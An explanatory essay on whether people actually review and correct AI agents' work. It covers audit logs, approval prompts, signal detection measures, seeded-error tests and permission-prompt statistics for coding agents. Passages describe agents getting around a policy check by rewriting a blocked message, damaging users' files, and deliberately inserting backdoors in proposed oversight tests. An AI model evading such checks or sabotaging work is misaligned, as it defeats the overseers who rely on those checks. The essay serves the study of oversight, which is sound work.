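# Do People Review and Correct What AI Systems Produce?

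## What is the difference between keeping a record of AI changes and reviewing them?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as opening files, editing records, running commands and sending messages. It chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Companies that sell agents often include some record of what the agent did and some way to undo its changes. These features make it possible for a person to check the work, but researchers have to observe people to learn whether they do check it and whether their checking removes the mistakes.

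Suppose the manager of a small charity asks an agent to turn this year's budget spreadsheet into next year's. The agent edits forty cells, entering new salaries, a higher rent and new formulas for the yearly totals. It records each edit in a log sheet, and the undo button works. Thirty-nine of the edits are right, but the new formula for the heating total leaves out December. The manager looks at the bottom line, finds it plausible and sends the file to her board. Nobody opens the log, which contains the faulty formula and the time of the edit.

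The charity is invented, but Excel's change history is real. According to Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel*, Excel keeps a record of supported changes for up to 365 days, including those made by Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. To see them, the user has to ask Copilot or open the Show Changes pane. The record may omit edits made in an unsupported version of Excel or with a feature that Excel does not track.

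DataSnipper's *Excel Agents Audit/Activity Log*, a help page from another vendor, more sharply separates recording from reviewing. Its spreadsheet agent writes one row per action to a log sheet. Users can hide that sheet without stopping the recording, so a full record can exist that nobody reads. A different setting, which users can change unless their employer decides otherwise, turns the recording off, but a user can still carefully review the workbook cell by cell without the log.

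### The terms, applied to the budget

The log sheet is a small *audit trail*, a stored record of what a system did, when, and on whose authority. The standard in the glossary entry *audit trail* from NIST, the US standards institute, is fairly strict: a record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of events. Forty rows with the time, the cell, the old and new formula and the manager's account name would probably meet it. A single row reading "updated totals" would not, but it would still count as a log in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), which uses the word loosely for any records that come from using an AI system, from prompts to error codes.

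A *provenance record* is information attached to an output about where it came from and how it was made. For the budget, that could be a note inside the file with the name of the agent and its model, the manager's request, and the payroll list behind the new salaries. For code, Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a signed statement that links each saved set of changes to the agent sessions behind it. They acknowledge that the signature proves only that a known signer produced the statement and that nobody has altered it since. The statement may still be incomplete or false. Their format requires the name of an accountable owner but makes the field for human reviewers optional, and in their worked example the same address fills both. A name in the reviewer field doesn't prove that the person reviewed the changes.

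A *trace* is the step-by-step account of an agent's actions that its user sees, for instance a sidebar listing "read the salary sheet" and "rewrote the totals". The audit trail may record the same events, but it is meant for people who have questions about them later.

*Rollback* means returning a file or system to an earlier saved state. Excel's Version History feature does this for a whole workbook. If the manager rolls the budget back to yesterday's copy, this removes the thirty-nine good edits along with the bad heating total.

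*Action approval* is a person's decision to allow or reject an agent's proposed step before it runs. For example, *Use Claude for Excel* describes a pop-up in Anthropic's spreadsheet add-in where the user must confirm before the agent uses functions that fetch outside data or run code. *Output review* is a person's inspection of finished AI work. The manager would be reviewing output if she compared the forty changed cells with what she had asked for. Anthropic advises users to "always review changes" before they finalize their work.

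Approving an agent's plan is not the same as reviewing its changes. A user could be right to approve the plan "Rewrite the yearly totals," but Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in how the agent carries it out. They add that when an agent asks for approval only after it has done something irreversible, the person is notified but has no control over the action.

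A *correction* is a change that removes an error without adding another. If the formula for the heating total leaves out December, extending it to include December is a correction. Typing the right total over the formula removes that error but adds a new one, because the total will no longer update when somebody revises the figure for March.

### Five steps from a record to a corrected error

For the log to lead to a right heating total, the manager has to do all of the following.

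1. Notice that there is something to check.
2. Open the record, or go to the changed cells themselves.
3. Understand what she is looking at.
4. Detect the error.
5. Fix it correctly.

The log gives her information for these steps, but she has to carry them out herself. If she stops before the last one, the board gets the wrong budget.

A log sheet helps least with noticing changes, because the user has to open its tab to see them. Other features help more, such as the highlighting in Anthropic's add-in, which marks every updated cell and at least puts the changes where the user can see them. But a manager who asked for the changes already knows that cells are different, and seeing forty of them highlighted tells her little else.

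People neglected logs long before there were AI agents. NIST's *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (2006) reports that system administrators, whose job included reading security logs, and their managers often treated this task as a low priority. More urgent work came first, many administrators had no training in it, and many found it boring and of little benefit for the time it took. They tended to turn to the logs after they had learned of a problem some other way. NIST gives no counts, so this is a standards body's considered opinion, not a measurement. But these administrators were professionals assigned to read logs, and someone without that duty, such as a charity manager with a budget due on Friday, has less reason to read a record of an AI's changes.

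NIST's catalogue of security controls deals with the problem by making two separate demands. In the version that the US government's cloud-security programme publishes, FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, one control requires an organization to generate audit records. Another requires it to review and analyze them, at a frequency the organization sets, for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity. There would be little point in the review control if generating the records brought the reading about by itself. (The EU's AI Act likewise treats logging and human oversight as separate duties.)

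Someone can open a record without understanding it. A manager might read an agent's log, for example, and still be unable to say which totals the agent rewrote. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests testing reviewers' understanding by giving them a sample of completed jobs and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have intervened. The organization then measures the reconstructions' accuracy, the time they took, and the reviewers' confidence. The paper reports no results for this test, but it is a good way to tell whether reviewers understood a record or only scrolled through it.

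Detecting errors is harder still, and there is at least some observational evidence on it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when they used a long display that listed the agent's steps and mixed in summaries. They had the trace in front of them and had been asked to verify the work, so they had no trouble noticing or opening it. Zhu and Cai warn that an operator who sees every action may likewise miss the one consequential action among hundreds.

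The budget shows why more detail doesn't necessarily help. The log row for the heating total is complete and accurate. It gives the cell, the time, and a formula that ends at the November column, but nothing in it marks the formula as a mistake. Unless someone has written a separate check, the reader has to know that December is in the next column and that a yearly total should include it. A record of what the agent did doesn't include what it should have done unless someone has added that.

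The manager could also skip the log and inspect the finished spreadsheet. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers regard this kind of inspection as central to overseeing any AI system. It also finds the field's evidence thin, because most of the literature is either controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, so people also need to supervise agents while they run. The two positions are compatible, since inspecting the output may be indispensable and still miss many errors, especially in a spreadsheet whose totals all look reasonable.

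Undo and rollback fix errors by restoring an earlier version, which is the right remedy when the agent has made a mess of the whole file. When only one formula among forty edits is bad, the manager needs a version with this year's changes and a working heating total, and no saved version has both.

### What an unread log is good for

A log can be useful even if nobody routinely reads it, because it can help explain a problem discovered later. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The company now has to find out what happened, whether the agent complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. The log must already exist and contain the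 information needed to answer these questions, but nobody needs to have read it before the complaint.

Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people tend to confuse. *Accountability* is the goal of being able to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility if it did not. *Auditability* means that a system leaves enough trustworthy evidence to do this. *Auditing* is the work of reconstructing events from that evidence. Their central claim is that an agent system must be auditable to be accountable.

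They then ask what an auditor would need, and arrive at five conditions. The record must

- let the auditor recover each relevant action, including its details;
- cover the whole run, with its retries, fallbacks and approvals;
- contain the fields needed to decide whether the agent followed a given rule;
- connect each action to everyone and everything responsible for it;
- carry protection against silent changes.

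A log needs to cover the agent's whole run. In one version of the email story, the agent first tries to send a different message, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the message, and a human approves the second attempt. An auditor whose log holds only the final email cannot tell whether the agent succeeded in the ordinary way or got around the rules. Missing fields cause a similar problem. If a rule requires user approval for a certain tool and the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many other events it contains.

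The strongest reason to keep logs that nobody reads regularly is that an investigator can search them a year later. The investigator can't add anything the system never captured, so somebody has to decide what to store before anyone knows what the question will be. Nian and colleagues tested a method for working out which agent wrote which part of a text after the logs are gone. With the agents' names removed, its attribution score was between 21.5 and 24.5 percent, compared with at most 4.2 percent for the baselines. They do not offer the method as a substitute for logging.

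Keeping a record also seems to take little time. A software gate that inspects each of an agent's actions before it runs, and writes a signed record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Even a quick human glance at each action would take far longer, which may be part of why companies provide logs much more readily than people to read them.

Their evidence has limits, most of which they list. All the measurements come from tools they built themselves. To show that current systems fall short, they scanned six open-source agent projects and counted 617 security findings, but these are at best indirect evidence about the quality of anyone's logs. They also never fully audited a working system. These limits don't weaken the argument about missing fields, which is a matter of logic.

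The argument is also only that accountability requires a usable record. It does not follow that somebody will catch the error when such a record exists. In the email story, the recipient catches it, after the disclosure. The log can then help the company work out which other customers received similar messages and what to change before the next one goes out. Similarly, when the charity's heating money runs out in December, the treasurer can open the log and find the faulty formula within minutes. That is very useful, but by then the board has been working from a wrong budget for a year.

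A person using a chatbot typically reads each answer before acting on it. An agent may take dozens or hundreds of steps between human checks. Later steps can build on earlier mistakes, and some steps, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The record grows with every step, but the time a person has to read it stays about the same.

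## How can one tell whether a review happened and whether it worked?

Software that runs AI agents can count reviewers' clicks on an approve button, the logs they open, the minutes they keep a file on screen and the characters they change. It can collect these numbers easily as people work. But they measure only what the reviewer did, and a person can open a file, spend ten minutes on it and change some wording without catching the mistake. Finding out whether a review worked requires knowing which errors the material contained, which is harder to learn.

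### Clicks, openings, minutes and edits

An approval click shows that somebody using a certain account pressed a button at a certain time, which is useful to know if a payment goes wrong. It is weak evidence of review, because a user who studied the request for five minutes leaves the same record as one who just wanted the pop-up to go away. An approval rate of 100 percent is also inconclusive, because the agent may have proposed only sensible steps. Zhu and Cai similarly warn against assuming that a person is in control just because a takeover button exists.

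Records of opened files can at least rule out a review. If the charity manager never opened the log or the changed cells, she can't have checked the edits. But a record that she opened the log doesn't show that she understood it, noticed the error or fixed it correctly. The records can also be wrong in both directions, since a preview pane may count as an opening and checking a printout leaves no record.

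Time spent is also better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. Nobody reads a forty-page contract in fifteen seconds, but a contract left open for forty minutes may or may not have been read carefully. Even time spent paying attention may not improve a review much. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had volunteers search noisy images for a faint letter T, standing in for a tumour. People took an average of 22.8 seconds to declare an image empty under one protocol and 13.5 seconds under the other. The slower protocol probably led people to catch more targets but also probably to make more false reports, and there was only weak evidence that it helped them tell images with a target from those without. Chen and Howe also cite an earlier experiment in which making people search longer on a difficult task did not reduce their misses.

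*Edit distance* is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn a draft into the final version. In the charity's budget, the faulty heating formula leaves out December because it adds columns B (January) to L (November). Correcting it means changing the L to an M, an edit distance of one. Rewording the cover note to the board, perhaps only as a matter of taste, could easily take three hundred. Edit distance therefore doesn't measure how much a change matters. A distance of zero is also ambiguous, because the manager may have read the draft closely and found it sound. The same caution applies to edit data on the drafts that AI writes for doctors.

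### Errors that turn up later, and errors that never do

When a treasurer discovers in December that the heating money has run out, he has found an error that the budget's reviewers missed. Counting the reviewers' clicks or the minutes they spent doesn't provide comparable evidence. But the number of errors found later depends on how hard anyone looks, so an office that hires a good auditor will seem more careless than one that never audits its budgets.

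One can estimate how many errors nobody found. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose an editor and an accountant check the same AI-written report separately. The editor finds 12 errors and the accountant finds 10, and 6 errors are on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors. The accountant found 6 of the editor's 12, so she seems to catch about half of what is there. If 10 errors are half of the total, the total is about 20:

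estimated total = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

The two of them found 16, which leaves an estimated 4 that both missed.

The accountant found half of the errors the editor found, but this suggests that she found half of all errors only if the two reviews are independent. She would have to be as likely to find an error he missed as one he found. Usually she won't be, because some errors are obvious to both people and others look plausible to everybody. Chen and Howe report this pattern from research on visual search, where searchers tend to miss the same targets. If the report also contains ten errors that neither the editor nor the accountant would recognize, the counts stay at 12, 10 and 6 and the estimate stays at 20, but the true number is 30.

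Other failures are easier to prevent. If the accountant sees the editor's comments before she starts, the overlap grows and the estimate falls. Splitting the report so that each reads mostly different pages reduces the overlap and raises the estimate sharply. Every item on either list must also be a real error. Small counts make the estimate unstable, since with 7 errors in common it would be about 17, and with 5 it would be 24. Because the most common failure makes the estimate too low, 20 is best treated as a rough minimum.

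### What planted errors add

In a seeded-error test, someone places known errors in the material and counts how many the reviewers catch, which avoids having to guess the total number of errors. At least one experiment with AI agents did this by planting a command among the steps that people were asked to approve.

The test can also locate the point at which a review breaks down. The chance that an error ends up corrected is a product of conditional probabilities, one for each of the five steps from a record to a fix:

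P(corrected) = P(noticed) × P(opened, if noticed) × P(understood, if opened) × P(detected, if understood) × P(fixed correctly, if detected)

It is hard to observe whether somebody noticed or understood something, so it makes sense to merge some of the steps. Suppose a company plants 100 errors in files that its agents have edited. Its staff open the files that contain 60 of them, detect half of those (30), and correctly fix 80 percent of the errors they detect (24).

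0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.24

Of the 100 errors, 76 remain uncorrected, even though none of the three rates sounds alarming. The company could truthfully report that its staff fix four out of five errors they detect.

The product also helps decide what to improve. If the staff opened every file and nothing else changed, they would correct 40 percent of the errors. If they instead caught every error in the files they already open, they would correct 48 percent. If they only fixed every error they already catch, they would correct 30 percent. These projections are optimistic because the factors affect each other. Staff who are told to open the remaining files may well read them less carefully than the files they chose to open.

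The 60 percent also has to be the share of all *errors* that are in opened files, which can differ a lot from the share of *files* opened. If staff open only a third of the files but pick the risky ones, those files might still contain 60 percent of the errors.

### The reviewer who rejects nearly everything

So far the test counts only the errors a reviewer catches. Suppose two reviewers, Ruth and Omar, each judge the same 100 documents, 20 of which contain a planted error. Both reject 18 of the 20. Ruth also rejects 8 of the 80 sound documents, and Omar rejects 68 of them. Omar catches as many errors as Ruth because he rejects almost everything.

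*Signal detection theory* distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell good from bad and her readiness to reject. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) takes the theory from a 1966 book by Green and Swets. In its basic form, the theory assumes that the reviewer feels some suspicion about every document. Her suspicion follows a bell curve with a low average for sound documents, and one of equal width with a higher average for wrong documents. She rejects a document when her suspicion exceeds her threshold.

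The calculation needs the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. It also needs the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages. When it is zero, the reviewer can't tell wrong documents from sound ones. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the averages. A negative c means the reviewer rejects documents readily, and a positive c means she tends to let them through.

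| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong documents rejected | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Sound documents rejected | 8 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Hit rate H | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.56 | 0.25 |
| Criterion c | 0.00 | −1.16 |

Omar can barely tell faulty documents from sound ones. Of the documents Ruth rejects, 18 out of 26 are wrong, compared with 18 out of 86 for Omar, so his colleagues will probably learn to ignore him.

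A third reviewer, Priya, approves nearly everything. She catches only 4 of the 20 wrong documents but wrongly rejects only 2 of the 80 sound ones. Despite her low hit rate, her d′ is about 1.1, far better than Omar's, and her c is about 1.4. If she moved to a neutral threshold with the same ability to tell wrong documents from sound ones, she would catch about 14 of the 20 but also reject about 23 sound documents. More training in recognizing errors is the obvious remedy for Omar, while Priya first needs a reason to act on smaller doubts.

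No value of c is right everywhere. A low threshold makes sense where a missed error could kill somebody and a second look takes a minute. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who take advice from an AI system and finds that the best threshold also depends on who is more accurate: if the AI is, readier acceptance improves results. (In that paper a negative c means readiness to *accept* advice, the reverse of the convention here, so anyone who compares values of c between studies should check the sign first.)

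A perfect hit rate or a false-alarm rate of zero makes z infinite, so researchers make small adjustments to avoid this. Chen and Howe, for instance, added half an incorrect response whenever a participant made no false alarms.

The share of errors a reviewer catches does not show how often it rejects correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models audited another assistant's recommendations, such as the best French restaurant in Nashville on a budget. Some recommendations violated one of the user's criteria, and the evidence of the violation was always visible to the auditors. The experiment varied how elaborately the assistant described its own checking. The auditors caught 99.3 percent of the errors when the assistant gave no description and 100 percent when it gave one of the most elaborate kind. The most susceptible auditor caught nearly all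 the errors in both conditions, but the share of correct recommendations it wrongly rejected rose from 58 percent to 96 percent.

These auditors weren't people, and the two best-known models among them barely reacted to the accounts, so the result is weak evidence of how a human reviewer would respond. Also, hits that are already at the ceiling can't rise along with false alarms, so it is hard to tell a shift in threshold from a loss of sensitivity. Chen and colleagues also checked whether an auditor that rejected a bad recommendation named the violated criterion, and 98 percent of the catches passed. This check would be useful for human reviewers too. If a test asked Omar to point to the error in each document, most of his 18 hits would probably disappear.

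A low d′ can result from the information available to the reviewer rather than from her ability. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats the monitoring of AI systems as signal detection, and it covers both whether the cues to a problem are accessible, observable and timely and whether the person can detect them. A manager who sees only the log row for the heating total, where nothing marks the formula as wrong, will have a d′ close to zero however careful she is.

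### When the reviewer has an answer of her own

In much of the research on people and AI, participants answer a question, such as whether a hotel review is fake, and then see the AI's answer. The simplest measures count agreement. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the *agreement fraction* as the share of final decisions that match the system's, and the *switch fraction* as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer. For numerical answers, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes *weight of advice* as the degree to which a person's answer moves toward the AI's. If someone first answers 100, sees the AI's answer of 200 and settles on 150, the weight is 0.5.

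These measures tell us how much people follow the AI, and it may or may not have deserved it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore split the cases by who was right at the start. The person answers alone, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. They define two ratios:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which she switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one ÷ cases in which she started out wrong and the AI was right

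relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which she kept her correct answer against the AI's wrong one ÷ cases in which she started out right and the AI was wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1. A person who scored 1 on both would take all the good advice that she needed and resist all the bad advice.

Suppose the charity's treasurer sorts 100 expense claims into valid and invalid before he sees the AI's verdicts. They agree on 70, and he leaves those answers unchanged. Of the 30 disagreements, the AI is right on 20 and the treasurer on 10. He switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 20 cases where it is right, so his RAIR is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. He keeps his own answer in only 4 of the 10 cases where he is right, so his RSR is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40. His final answers match the AI's on 91 of the 100 claims, but one can't tell from that figure alone whether he judged the AI's answers well or accepted them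 too readily.

Schemmer and colleagues also propose a test of whether the reliance is good enough. The person and the AI together must outperform either one alone. If 65 of the 70 agreed answers are correct, the treasurer alone gets 75 claims right and the AI alone gets 85. Together they get 65 + 15 + 4 = 84. The treasurer's review therefore made the result slightly worse than if the charity had accepted all of the AI's verdicts. If he had kept his own correct answer on two more claims, the total would have been 86 and the review would have passed the test. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a more demanding benchmark, the best result possible from combining the information in both answers.

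Separating results by whether the AI's advice was correct can change the interpretation of an experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from people following correct advice more often. They overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference well within chance. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally that accuracy and agreement scores don't show whether a design has shifted people's threshold for accepting evidence.

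These ratios are awkward to apply to the review of agents' work, partly because of the cases they exclude. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start, because they can't tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply thought the same. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes them too. The exclusion is sound, but it also removes the 5 claims that the treasurer and the AI both got wrong, which are the errors that a review will let through.

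The method also needs the person's own answer from before they saw the AI's. That is easy to get for a hotel review but impractical for next year's budget, because the person would first have to draft the whole budget by hand. Asking for a first answer may well also change how people behave. *A Decision Theoretic Framework* counts it as an advantage that participants have to consider their own prediction and can't simply anchor on the AI's recommendation, but people in an ordinary office can.

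Researchers have not settled on these measures either. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found no consensus on metrics among 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, 20 of which had novices as participants. Raees and Papangelis also point out that asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute, because someone can rely on advice without trusting it, or trust an adviser and still reject a particular answer.

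### Pretend weapons in real luggage

Airports give seeded-error tests to working staff, and researchers were already analysing the results in 2005. In *threat image projection*, the X-ray machine adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener stops the bag, as they should, and gives feedback that screeners almost never get from real threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88 percent at one European airport and cites earlier values of about 80 and 90 percent.

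Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose scores fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass an image test before they go back to work. In the United States, officers who miss a secret monthly target can be sent to remedial training, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by GAO, the agency that audits the federal government for Congress. GAO also found that airports had not sent all their results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software, and that the gaps limited the use of the data for training.

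Projection is supposed to improve detection as well as measure it, because people miss more of what they rarely see (the *prevalence effect*). Chen and Howe cite a simulated baggage task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people have fewer hits and fewer false alarms, and they declare a bag clear sooner. In the terms used above, their criterion shifts toward letting bags through.

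People become less willing to report a target when targets are rare, and planting extra targets reverses this. In one experiment that Chen and Howe describe, volunteers searched 1,000 bags, only 2 percent of which held a target. The researchers mixed in ten bursts of 40 bags, half of which held a target, and gave feedback during the bursts. The volunteers no longer missed a larger share of the rare targets than of the common ones, but they raised more false alarms, and d′, which measures how well they told targets from non-targets, stayed about the same. Two later studies used the technique with professionals, one with cervical cancer screeners and one with airport screeners, and d′ also improved in both.

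Chen and Howe used more planted targets, which raised the share of images containing a T from 4 percent to 44 percent. They told their volunteers about this because they thought nobody could deceive radiologists about it in a real clinic. Hits increased, and false alarms probably did too. In a second experiment, with fuzzy ovals that looked more like tumours, both increased and sensitivity (d′) hardly changed. They concluded that the method did not deserve a clinical trial.

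That conclusion is a little less discouraging than it sounds, because the study compared one initial reader who saw planted targets with two who saw none, at the same workload. Equal performance is therefore a respectable result. Overall, there is good evidence that planted targets make people more willing to raise an alarm. The evidence that they also make people better at telling threats from harmless objects is mixed, and it seems stronger for professionals than for volunteers.

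The prevalence effect also makes it harder to measure how well people review AI work. If a company plants errors in every third file, its staff may catch a larger share of them than they would if errors were rarer. Many experiments have the same problem. The AI adviser in Schemmer and colleagues' study was right 86 percent of the time, but they chose the cases so that half of the advice participants saw was wrong. If the prevalence effect carries over to documents and code, reviewers whose AI errs once in fifty files will catch a smaller share of its errors than such experiments suggest.

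Planting only a few errors keeps the test closer to normal conditions but yields little data. A reviewer who catches 4 out of 5 planted errors has a hit rate of 80 percent, with a standard 95 percent confidence interval from about 28 percent to over 99 percent. For a reviewer who catches 40 out of 50, the interval is about 66 to 90 percent. An organization can pool results from many reviewers to get a decent estimate of their average hit rate, but it shouldn't discipline an individual reviewer based on five planted errors.

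### Objections to planted errors

Planted errors may not resemble real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 working screeners rate 600 projected images, and the screeners judged 34 percent of them unrealistic. The share was 65 percent for images of loose items in a tray and 8 percent for images of bags and suitcases. A projected bomb can seem to float at a 45-degree angle to a laptop that lies flat, and some guns lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put one. Unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues expect the hit rate to overstate the share of real threats screeners would catch. They still consider it a fair way to compare screeners, because those who do well on projected threats also do well on a separate certification test.

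Anyone who tests the review of AI work by planting errors will have the same problem. A misspelt name is easy to plant, but catching it shows only that the reviewer notices misspellings, and the errors that matter are more like the heating total. The best errors to plant are probably ones the AI has made before. Even these are a biased sample, because they exclude the kinds of error that nobody has ever noticed.

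More realistic tests have problems too. The US screening agency also sends testers to smuggle actual prohibited items through live checkpoints. GAO later reported that in 2015 the agency had found deficiencies in how it ran those tests.

A planted error could also end up in real work. Airports avoid this because the gun exists only on the screen, so a screener who misses it lets through an ordinary suitcase. But if a manager misses a wrong figure planted in a budget, it goes to the board. The safest method is to plant the error in a copy and release only the original. If that isn't possible, someone outside the review has to keep a list of planted errors and hold back each file until those errors are removed. For an agent's actions, the planted step must do nothing when the user approves it.

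Testing whether oversight catches more serious sabotage requires a more elaborate set-up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI developers instruct a model to subvert their own research, for example by inserting backdoors, and measure the share of attempts that their oversight catches. The paper recommends running the test in an isolated copy of the working environment and rates its feasibility as low to moderate. It also acknowledges that a controlled experiment doesn't quite measure oversight in real work.

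Some reviewers also learn to recognize the test. An ethnographer cited by Riz à Porta and colleagues found that screeners could identify some projected images because they looked artificial. This can inflate scores, and it might also lead a screener to search for signs of projection instead of weapons. In an office, reviewers might recognize a test because a file arrives at an odd hour or contains an error in a style that the AI never uses. A tester can check for this by asking reviewers afterwards which errors they thought were planted. If they caught nearly all the planted errors they suspected and few of the other planted errors, the overall hit rate mostly reflects their skill at spotting tests.

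All of these methods require someone to know the right answer, which is easy for a sum that should include December but harder for a judgment about fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses people who oversee an AI hiring system and must, among other things, prevent unfair decisions. The system's developer and the company using it may define fairness differently, so nobody can plant an "unfair" decision that everyone would agree the reviewer should reject. According to the paper, expert testimony is the only workable way for now to prove that a reviewer deferred too much to the machine in such cases.

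## Do people check what an AI agent is about to do before they approve it?

Most of the evidence on how people approve AI agents' actions comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale. A coding agent reads and edits the files of a software project and runs commands on the programmer's computer. The wrong command could delete a folder or change a live database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from spring 2026, describes the standard safeguard at the time in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Before the agent ran a command or modified a file, it showed the user the step and waited for them to approve or reject it. Users could also click "don't ask again", write a standing rule that allowed certain commands, or start a session with no prompts.

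The prompt displays a command's text, which can be a poor guide to its effects. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes the usual one-line command. That line is harmless in one project folder and destructive in another, because the tools it sets off differ. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) looks into 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt told the user too little about what the command would do. (Some reports belong to both groups.)

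### Why a 97 percent approval rate proves little

According to the spring post, Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent. Anthropic takes the later figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, but it adds that when Claude presents a plan for a task, users reject it 39 percent of the time.

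Many users may well approve prompts by reflex, but an approval rate can't show whether they do. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of prompts, barely less than the 100 percent approved by a user who never reads them. Users actually approve 97 percent, which means they reject 30 prompts in 1,000. At least 29 of those rejections would stop commands that weren't dangerous, perhaps because the user wanted the agent to do the job another way. The dangerous command could be among the 30 rejections or the 970 approvals.

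Automatic reviewers get more credit than people for approving nearly every request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic substitute for the human approver accepts about 99 percent of requests, and presents this as evidence that the substitute rarely gets in the way. That is fair, since most requests are harmless, but for the same reason a human approval rate of 97 percent isn't evidence of carelessness.

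The comparison with plans doesn't establish whether users check commands before approving them. The 39 percent figure does show that users read plans and disagree with them. But a plan proposes how to do the work, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a different one. A command that lists the files in a folder gives a user much less to object to. The rise from 93 to 97 percent also doesn't show that users became less careful, because the users, the models and the commands all changed in the meantime.

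Users' settings are better evidence, since nobody can review a prompt that never appears. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allow every shell command. Another 43 percent allow all commands that start with, for example, "python", which is nearly as permissive because such a command can run almost any program. The wording suggests that the last two figures are shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of the rule-writers, about a quarter of all users did. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

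OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" of internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file permanently allowed a command that launches another copy of the agent in its no-prompt mode. These users presumably know the risks better than most people because they work at an AI company.

Switching off prompts isn't necessarily reckless, because some programmers first confine the agent to an isolated environment where it can't do much damage. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 82.2 percent of the practitioners who answered the permission questions said they were more willing to grant a request in such an environment. Anthropic's figures don't separate these sessions from those in which the agent has unrestricted access to somebody's laptop. In either case,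 nobody checks the individual actions before they happen.

### One dangerous command in an ordinary session

The August post also reports a seeded-error test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt had its text replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed.

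The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, an automatic checker that can take the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic reports that only the checker stopped 800 of the commands and only the person stopped 6. By subtraction, both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
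|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the checker, the testers caught 6. If people like these had also reviewed the commands the checker let through, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

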